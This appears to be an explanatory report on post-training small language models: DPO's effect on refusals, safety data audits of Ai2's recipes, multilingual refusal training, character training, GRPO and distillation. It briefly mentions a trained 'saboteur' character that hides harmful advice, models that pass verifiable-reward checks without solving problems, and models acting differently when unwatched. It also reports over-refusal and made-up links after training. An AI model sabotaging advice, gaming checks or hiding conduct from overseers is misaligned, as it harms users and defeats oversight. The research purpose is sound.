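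### The safety prompts in Tülu 3

Ai2 made safety one of the core skills of Tülu 3, along with others such as maths and coding. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts for SFT concerned safety, as did about 64,000 of the 425,000 available for DPO. These included plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as being unable to fulfil them.

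The table gives the average score on six safety tests after each stage of training. The last column shows the score for Meta's own assistant, built on the same base model.

| Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | Final model | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

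At the two smaller model sizes, Ai2's models scored much better than Meta's on the safety tests. That lead probably overstates the difference in safety, because Ai2 used these tests to guide its work. It held back some tests until the end for every other skill, but not for safety.

The scores were highest after SFT, and DPO lowered them at all three sizes, even though the preference data included tens of thousands of safety prompts. An average over six tests can't show which kinds of request caused the drop, or how often the models refused harmless ones. Ai2 is also much larger than a typical small team. But it published the data, so others can reuse the safety prompts without writing their own.

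### How training to refuse can backfire

DPO can weaken refusals even when every pair in the dataset is about refusing, because its loss can fall while both answers become less likely. In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected answers started with log-probabilities of −50 and −48. If training lowered them to −55 and −60, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.40, even though the chosen answer would have become about 150 times less likely.

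Direct preference optimization can make chosen answers less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This seems to have happened in Hugging Face's constitutional model. Its page on the Hub, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, lists average implicit rewards of −9.9 for chosen answers and −14.5 for rejected ones, so both kinds had become less likely than under the reference model.

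Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must gain what these two lose. This is harmless if the winners are just different wordings of the chosen answer. Here is an invented case in which it isn't:

| Answer to a harmful request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 40% | 24% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 35% | 9% |
| Compliance | 25% | 67% |

The probability of the polite refusal has fallen by a smaller proportion than that of the curt one, so the DPO loss drops slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. Meanwhile, the model goes from refusing three-quarters of the time to refusing a third of the time.

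Razin and colleagues produced the same effect with one-word answers. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation starts with the list of numbers, $W_z$, that a model's last layer stores for each token z. For tokens other than the two in the pair, training changes the log-probability at a rate of

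$$c\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle + \text{a term shared by all these tokens}$$

where c is positive and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose the first number measures denial and the second measures emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, −1). Multiplying this by the numbers for "Yes" gives +0.5, so "Yes" gains. The two answers share most of their meaning, and subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is a push away from strong denial, which also favours agreement. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, and they rarely have such tidy meanings.

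The researchers then tried to make two assistants, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. A judge model marked which answers were refusals, and a refusal always beat an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. The assistants already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

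After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal, and the researchers weren't trying to keep the models helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

Raheja and Pochhi attribute likelihood displacement to the limits of offline data. In this experiment, though, each model was trained on answers it had generated itself before training began, so using a model's own answers isn't enough to avoid the problem.

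Razin and colleagues propose removing the pairs whose answers look too similar to the model. Their score adds up the model's internal vectors at each token of an answer, giving $h_w$ for the chosen answer and $h_l$ for the rejected one, and compares the totals:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

Training on preference pairs with high scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers the most. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also kept refusal rates from falling, but it raised them less than filtering did.

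Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score highest. A team might therefore get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. That would fit the results of Xu and colleagues, whose model became safer but much less helpful when they dropped pairs with matching safety labels.

Researchers are still refining the DPO loss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute poor safety results to models learning the two answers in a preference pair unevenly. Their method, described in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, adjusts how strongly training acts on each answer.

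### Refusals in Portuguese and Hausa

Two projects from October 2026 tried safety training in languages that large developers have neglected. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), working at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, tried it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Brazilian Portuguese. Before safety training, the model refused only 1 to 3% of harmful requests.

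The laboratory tried DPO three times, twice on an earlier version of the model, and failed each time. In the second attempt, the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues point out that the training figures measure how the model ranks two fixed texts, not what it writes when responding freely to a user.

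The average implicit reward of the chosen refusals reached 0.85 with β at 0.1, so a typical refusal had become about 4,900 times more likely. If it started with a probability of one in a million, it would still appear only about 0.5% of the time. DPO's implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so a model that almost never refuses needs an enormous increase in the probability of refusal before the difference is noticeable.

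SFT worked much better. The team used LoRA to train on a final mix of 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, and 1,700 ordinary instructions. The model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The team read the six answers to harmful requests that its program had not counted as refusals and found only one real failure.

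The model needed enough ordinary instructions in its training mix to keep it from refusing harmless requests. In a small test, an earlier version trained with only 11% ordinary instructions refused all 16 harmful requests but also half of the 34 harmless ones. When Menezes and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 50% and changed nothing else, wrong refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, though both figures come from only those 34 harmless requests. The model is also weak in general, scoring close to chance on Brazilian exams, so even if it complied with a harmful request, it would be less useful to a criminal than a stronger model.

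In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) worked on safety training in Hausa, which more than 200 million people speak. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, had people correct 3,000 of them, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant with LoRA on two A100 GPUs. They used Google's Gemini to grade the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the table, refusal quality measures how well the model wrote its refusals in Hausa, on a scale from 0 to 1.

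| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT on all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Gemini counted all five models as refusing every harmful prompt. The untrained model got this result because it could barely write Hausa, so it couldn't give useful instructions for anything. A team that measured only refusals would have concluded that the model was already completely safe before training.

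Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to. The evidence for the claim about DPO is weak, because after DPO the models scored almost the same as the untrained model on every measure, including helpfulness. DPO may have undone what SFT had taught. The 7,000 uncorrected examples helped SFT but made almost no difference to DPO. The researchers' explanation is that both answers in those pairs were safe.

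### Character from a written constitution

Large developers also train an assistant's character, meaning its manner and apparent values, but publish little about how. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first openly released version of this training. Its four authors include experienced researchers such as Lambert of Ai2 and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The chosen answers came from a larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, which responded to prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The model being trained answered the same prompts without a constitution to produce the rejected answers. DPO with LoRA then trained this model to behave as if it had been given the constitution. The researchers also added an SFT term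 to the loss, which is one of the remedies for likelihood displacement.

In the second stage, the DPO-trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them with SFT. To test whether the character was more than a role, the researchers had the original model answer a first question and the trained model answer the user's follow-up, "Tell me more". A classifier then predicted the intended character from the second answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages.

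Maiya and colleagues repeated this for 11 characters on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report little or no loss of general ability. This is mostly right, but Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell from 54.7 to 47.9 after training on a character meant to put humanity's interests first. Another character was a saboteur that hides harmful suggestions in helpful-sounding advice. The method worked for this one too, so it can spread bad values as easily as good ones. They restricted access to the risky models.

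They measured how answers sounded and which traits a model tended to show, not how often it refused harmful requests. In their example, several characters decline to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style. The original Llama also refused, so the training changed the tone of the refusal but not the decision.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) applies a similar idea directly to safety by training models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from a written policy. It cut successful attacks on one difficult jailbreak test by up to 45.6%. For comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 94.4% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest before ordinary safety SFT, and 81.6% after it.

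### Conduct that these tests leave out

These projects copied refusals, a tone of voice and a set of stated values. They tested the results mostly by judging single answers to short prompts. They didn't give a model tools and a task lasting hours to see whether it would take a harmful shortcut, or check whether it behaved differently when it believed nobody was watching. A model could do very well on all the tests they used and still behave badly in either situation.

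Longer prompts can also make models less safe. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful aims they had to piece together from fragments of a long text. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe responses only 34.2% of the time on average. Two versions with extra safety training did better but still missed many of these aims. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 1.6% for the original.

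Reading a model's ordinary answers may not reveal what training has put into it. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), a small group at LASR Labs reran the DPO stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with data altered to give it harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The group also trained in the same quirks with other methods, adjusted so that each version showed them about equally often. For most versions, another language model that read samples of the answers without being told what to look for almost never identified the quirk. Tools that examine a model's internal workings varied widely in their success, and they often did worst on the quirks that the group had mixed into the normal DPO data.

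## What do the standard recipes teach about harmful requests?

Most small teams download a public recipe with its preference data instead of designing their own safety training, so their models learn how to respond to harmful requests from that data. In 2026, researchers audited the best-documented recipes, those of Ai2, and found that the DPO stage made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 had included safety examples in both SFT and DPO, whereas Zephyr's makers had openly left safety out. The main cause seems to be a small share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a doubtful request and the rejected answer refuses. Removing about 5% of the preference pairs was enough to reverse the effect, but some of the removed pairs had also trained the models to stop refusing harmless requests.

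### A word limit that undid refusals

The first case came from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Ai2 publishes a version of Olmo 2 7B from each stage of training, so anyone can compare the model before and after DPO. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe harmful requests that both versions refused when nothing was added to them. When an instruction about length, tone or format followed the request, the SFT version still refused, but the DPO version often complied. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO version refused it in all 100 attempts, but complied 95% of the time when a word limit was added.

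For the main test, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each version answered every prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. The share of harmful answers was much higher for the DPO version than for the SFT version, but only when the prompt included the formatting instruction. The difference was even larger for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2.

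The researchers chose prompts that fitted the pattern, so the test can't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem. It may be fairly rare. Of 8,000 new harmful requests written by another model, only 150 met the strict condition that the DPO version gave harmful answers with a formatting instruction and every other combination gave none.

### From the behaviour back to the data

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared two kinds of change. For each of the 150 requests, they fed both versions' answers through the SFT model and recorded its average internal activations, written h below. The average difference between the two gives a vector v that represents what DPO changed. They then calculated the same kind of difference for every preference pair and measured how closely it pointed in the direction of v:

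$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big(h(y_j^{\mathrm{DPO}}) - h(y_j^{\mathrm{SFT}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{score}_i = \cos\big(v,\; h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})\big)$$

A high score means the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's.

In all five of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Four of the prompts asked for crude or sexual comedy about real people or fictional characters, and the fifth asked for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. None resembles a request for disinformation, so the model seems to have learned more generally to comply when a prompt gives detailed style instructions.

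The five lowest-scoring pairs showed the opposite pattern, with a refusal as the chosen answer. The dataset therefore favored compliance in some pairs and refusal in others, and the ranking doesn't explain why the pairs favoring compliance had the stronger effect.

### Three repairs and their cost

A high score doesn't prove that a pair caused the behaviour. To test this, Xiao and Aranguri changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT version each time. The table shows how much the rate of harmful answers fell, relative to a model trained on the unchanged data.

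| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse maths |
| Drop every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No clear change in maths |

The third repair is blunt, because dropping four of the twenty models that wrote the answers in this dataset would remove about 37% of the pairs if all twenty contributed equally. The researchers also ranked the source models in four ways and got a different set of four to drop each time. The 84% is probably the best of those results, so part of it may be luck.

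Scoring all the pairs took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $30. Having GPT-5-mini rate every answer for toxicity cost $500, and a method based on gradients cost about $320. Both alternatives were better at picking out the worst few thousand pairs, but the $30 method worked best when the researchers removed 30,000.

The $30 doesn't include the cost of making v. To find the 150 examples, each version of the model answered 8,000 prompts 100 times with formatting instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. That scoring would cost about $2,000 at the price per answer the researchers paid to rate the dataset. A team could probably manage with far fewer answers, but it would still have to know which behaviour it was looking for and pay to repeat DPO afterwards.

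### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before anyone trained on it. They worked mainly with Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. They describe two versions of this approach, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging.

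Both use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a refusal, a table or a discussion of scripture. The researchers ran every chosen and rejected answer through an SFT-trained Llama 3.1 8B model, recorded which features were active, and then grouped related features into concepts.

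The first version also sorts the pairs into 512 topics, without looking at which answer won. For each pair i and each concept m, made up of a set of features $R_m$, it calculates

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\big(\mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in } y_w] - \mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in } y_l]\big)$$

The value u is positive if the concept appears more in the chosen answer and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. The prediction for a topic is the average of u inside the topic minus its average everywhere else. As an invented example, suppose the refusal concept averages −0.5 in pairs about crime fiction and +0.1 in the rest. The difference is −0.6, so the prediction is that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime fiction. Comparing each topic with the rest of the data removes general effects, such as chosen answers being longer and therefore activating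 more features.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9).

The second version selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express some concept and looks at how their chosen and rejected answers differ. Its R² was only 0.58, perhaps because many of these groups make up about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. But it can find odd behaviour in narrow contexts that the first version would average away.

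These results are impressive, but the researchers checked them on one model, using prompts from Dolci itself. The method also predicts which concepts will become more or less common, not how often jailbreaks will succeed, which the researchers still had to measure by training and testing models.

### Better scores, weaker refusals

They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci, and the largest on the 337,000 pairs that Ai2 had assembled for Tülu 3 70B. DPO raised average accuracy on 17 reasoning and maths tests by 3 to 12 points. It also raised the share of harmful answers in every model and almost eliminated refusals of harmless requests. Each cell of the table gives the average rate of harmful answers on a set of safety tests, then the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

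| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO without 5% of the pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 11.2% | 21.7% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 4.0% | 4.0% / 15.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 10.4% | 13.2% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 10.0% | 14.3% / 0.0% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 3.4% / 3.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 11.6% | 19.7% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

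The rate of harmful answers rose slightly for Olmo 3 7B and more than doubled for Tülu 3 70B. Meta's Llama base model also became less safe when Goodfire trained it on Dolci, so a team that downloads the dataset for its own model should expect a similar problem.

Ai2 had already published evidence of the decline, since its safety scores for Tülu 3 fell after DPO at every model size. But a team that looked only at the overall average could easily have missed the drop. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues reported that this average, which includes safety, rose from 77.5 to 79.6 after DPO.

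Goodfire compared models before and after DPO, but Ai2's released Olmo 3 models also go through reinforcement learning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) at Cognizant AI Lab tested the published 7-billion-parameter versions after each stage of training. They also found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers, both in the ordinary assistant and in the version that reasons at length before answering.

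Later reinforcement learning brought the rate of unsafe answers down again on one of the two tests, SORRY-Bench, where the finished assistant answered 3.9% of prompts unsafely, still above the 3.0% after SFT. On the other test, AILuminate, the finished assistant's rate was 9.8%, about twice the 4.8% after SFT. The finished assistant was still far safer than the base model, which gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the prompts on both tests.

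### Why compliance won

After DPO on Dolci, the model complied with new requests that the SFT version had refused. These requests used a fictional setting to make a harmful answer seem acceptable. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that many of the preference pairs responsible for this change contain the same kind of request, with a chosen answer that complies and a rejected one that refuses.

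Such pairs could easily enter a dataset by accident. Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 both used GPT-4o's scores to select the chosen answer. If a judge rewards answers for following instructions, as in UltraFeedback, a refusal will usually score badly. In Dolci's delta learning pairs, the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, even if the larger model complied and the smaller one refused.

Dolci does contain pairs meant to teach refusals. One of its safety sources is CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model should decline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Ai2's recipe, lists 2,203 preference pairs from CoCoNot, less than 1% of Dolci. The 5% of pairs that Bhalla and colleagues removed come to about 13,000, so they could easily have outweighed CoCoNot's contribution, though Dolci may have other safety pairs.

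Removing 5% of the pairs brought harmful answers down to the SFT level or below in all four models, which suggests those pairs were the main cause. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, since it can weaken refusals even when every chosen answer is a refusal.

### Were the pairs mistakes?

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. They are probably right about requests that would help someone commit a crime, but the pairs they list are much less clear. Many people would want an assistant to write a rude poem about a politician. One of the lowest-scoring pairs rewards a model for refusing to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme, which looks more like a labelling error than the poem does.

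So some of the pairs that reward compliance may have been correcting excessive caution, and the test results support this. The four models refused 10 to 12% of harmless requests after SFT and at most 2.4% after DPO. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the suspect pairs, wrongful refusals rose again in every model, to between 2.4 and 6.8%, so some of the removed pairs must have been useful.

DPO can make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more or less willing to answer everything. The models trained without the suspect pairs gave no more harmful answers than the SFT versions and refused fewer harmless requests. A preference pair doesn't record why an answer won, so a model has to learn from many examples whether a refusal lost because the request was harmless or because the judge favored compliance, which is easier when fewer of the examples are bad.

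### Filtering and reward shaping

To choose which pairs to remove, Bhalla and colleagues compared the SFT model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and they scored every answer by how far its activations pointed in that direction. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's score most exceeded the chosen answer's.

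Reward shaping keeps all the pairs and puts the same scores into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \lambda(\tilde{s}_w - \tilde{s}_l)\big)$$

Here m is the usual DPO margin, $\tilde{s}_w$ and $\tilde{s}_l$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers in standard deviations, and λ is a negative number. Suppose the scores differ by 1 and λ is −2. At the start of training, every pair normally has a weight of 0.50 in the update. With the extra term, the weight rises to 0.88 if the chosen answer is the refusal and falls to 0.12 if the rejected answer is, so the model learns about seven times as much from the first kind of pair. A team can make λ more negative to teach refusing more strongly than the data alone would.

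Bhalla and colleagues consider reward shaping the most consistent of their methods. It produced the fewest harmful answers (0.3% for Tülu 3 70B), but in three of the four models it also led to more refusals of harmless requests than SFT. Compared with SFT, filtering improved accuracy and reduced wrongful refusals in all four models without increasing harmful answers. For a team that wants a useful assistant, filtering looks like the better default.

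Filtering is also easy. A team needs a set of harmful and harmless prompts, one pass through the data, and a program that deletes rows, and then it runs DPO as usual. At the rate Xiao and Aranguri paid, a pass through Dolci with a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $20. Other repairs were less dependable. Changing the model's activations during training hardly helped the 70-billion-parameter model until the researchers redesigned the method, and adding special instructions to the training prompts didn't consistently help.

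### Behaviour that filtering didn't remove

Dolci also taught habits that few people would think to test for. After DPO, the Llama model praised users more when they asked confused questions about physics. It also wrote more enthusiastically in a genre of fan fiction where characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. On 100 prompts asking for help with sensitive topics, it made up 412 links, compared with 37 before DPO.

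These were much harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, and the model still produced 354 made-up links. Removing the fan-fiction pairs made almost no difference. The researchers found many more examples of fan fiction in the SFT data, so the model may have learned it there, and DPO may have strengthened it indirectly.

Other researchers have found that filtering often works poorly. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B learns in SFT, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples with several methods, removed the 10 or 25% that seemed most responsible for each behaviour, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model still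 told users "your feelings are valid" after they removed 10% of the data, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples had contained a phrase like that.

The main exception was refusal. When Rosser and Lee removed the examples that taught it, the model refused less. Training on coding problems alone brought out several of the other habits but didn't make the model refuse more. Refusals returned when they added refusal examples to the coding problems. They suspect the model had already learned most of the other habits before SFT as part of acting like an assistant, so almost any chat data could bring them out. Refusing seems to depend more on specific examples.

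These experiments used LoRA on a 1% sample of the data and studied SFT instead of DPO, so their results may not carry over exactly. But they agree with Goodfire's results, since in both cases filtering changed how often a model refused and had little effect on several other behaviors. This also means a team could remove a model's refusals by accident. Deleting every refusal from a dataset because the answers seem unhelpful will probably make the model less safe.

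### Who could check

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings. It is building the techniques into Silico, a product for companies that train models, and invites readers of its summary to sign up for early access. The summary also says that the repair improves both safety and performance, without mentioning that wrongful refusals rose compared with ordinary DPO. But the full paper includes those figures and the failed repairs, and Latif and colleagues independently confirmed that safety declined after DPO.

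In a September post, Ai2 (2026) acknowledged that preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and presented the audit as an argument for open development. Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, told Ai2 that the team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed to a particular effect". The post did not announce a corrected version of Dolci or Olmo 3.

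Ai2 also has something to gain from this account, but its argument is sound. The audits needed the individual preference pairs, the models before and after DPO, and enough detail to repeat the training. Very few developers release all of these. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Mistral and Meta have also used DPO, but outsiders can't search their preference data for pairs like the ones in Dolci, so Ai2's recipes may be no worse than theirs.

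## Is current post-training still within a small team's reach?

Much of current post-training is still within a small team's reach, as long as the model is small and the tasks are short. A small team can run the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's R1 on one GPU, and TRL has had a stable trainer for on-policy distillation since August 2026 at the latest. The complete recipe of a leading 2026 model is out of reach because it involves training several specialist models on hundreds of thousands of tasks, some of which take more than an hour per attempt. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is still cheap, but teaching it to behave well through long tasks with tools is expensive.

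### DeepSeek R1 and answers that a program can check

Part of DPO's appeal was that the model didn't have to write anything during training. R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed how much a model could gain from writing during training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, and used the result to seed reasoning behaviour for the main run. R1 itself went through SFT on worked-out reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT on a selection of its own answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

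The central part was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that the Tülu 3 paper had introduced two months earlier. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code on test cases. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. RLVR has no learned reward model to train or exploit, but the model being trained can still find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

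Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works only where a program can check whether an answer is good, which excludes most questions of tone and judgement. For maths and code, it made generating answers a central part of training again.

### Four answers to one sum

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in February 2024, replaces PPO's value model with a comparison between answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of G answers, and each one's advantage, a measure of how well it did compared with the group, is

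$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes four answers, one of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
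| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of those in the other three, in proportion to the advantages. As in PPO, a limit stops any one update from changing these probabilities too much. If three of the four answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

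If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When the model solves a problem in 25% of attempts, a group of four contains both right and wrong answers 68% of the time, but at a 1% success rate this falls to about 4%. A team therefore needs problems that its model can already solve sometimes. Hugging Face plans to have TRL warn users when the rewards in a group are nearly identical.

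By the calculation used earlier, dropping the value model and the reward model cuts the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model from PPO's 252 GB to 126 GB, the same as for DPO. In exchange, GRPO has to generate more text, since it needs several answers to every prompt. It also gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, so when a solution starts well but ends up wrong, training makes the good opening steps less likely along with the mistake.

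### Specialists and a single student

When a team trains one model on maths, code and tool use together, progress in one area may cause losses in another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. To address it, Xiaomi trains in three stages. It first runs SFT to produce a general assistant. It then trains separate copies of that assistant, mostly with reinforcement learning, to specialise in fields such as coding, search, mathematics or safety. Finally, it uses these specialists as teachers for a single student model.

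The last stage is on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of prompt scores every token according to how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Xiaomi uses the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\mathrm{outcome}}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position t, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the optional last term adds a reward for the finished answer, as in GRPO. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the first term is log 2, or 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 10%, the term is −1.39. An answer of 500 tokens gets 500 separate scores this way, where GRPO gives it one. And because the student wrote the answer, it gets corrections for the mistakes it really makes, which SFT on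 a teacher's answers can't provide.

After distillation, Xiaomi's student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On a set of competition maths problems, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the maths teacher's 93.9. But the student scored 45.4 on a web-search test where the best teacher scored 51.7, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These results contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every field.

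Other developers took up the recipe within months. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and compared their probabilities with the student's across the whole vocabulary, not only for the token the student chose. Lambert and Timbers say that specialists suit large organisations, since separate groups can train them at the same time. As exceptions, they note that Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention the method and that Z.ai trained GLM-5 through successive stages of reinforcement learning.

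A small team can't assume that it can download the best available teacher instead of training its own. *MOPD* (2026) tested the method on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Training was stable with teachers that had started from the same model as the student, but became unstable when the researchers replaced the maths teacher with a much larger Qwen model. With one form of the loss, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and scores on two tests fell from 51.8 and 64.8 to below 1. With the other form, scores on the same tests fell by between 6 and 14 points. The experiment covered only one outside teacher and one student, so it doesn't rule out borrowing a stronger model.

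### More than half of the compute

At Cornell University in November 2026, Lambert argued that "frontier, complete post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes, and compared it to pretraining at the start of 2023. Lambert thinks enough funding and commitment could solve the problem.

Lambert's main evidence is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert took from the news site OfficeChai. In that estimate, post-training rises from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and neither company publishes such a breakdown.

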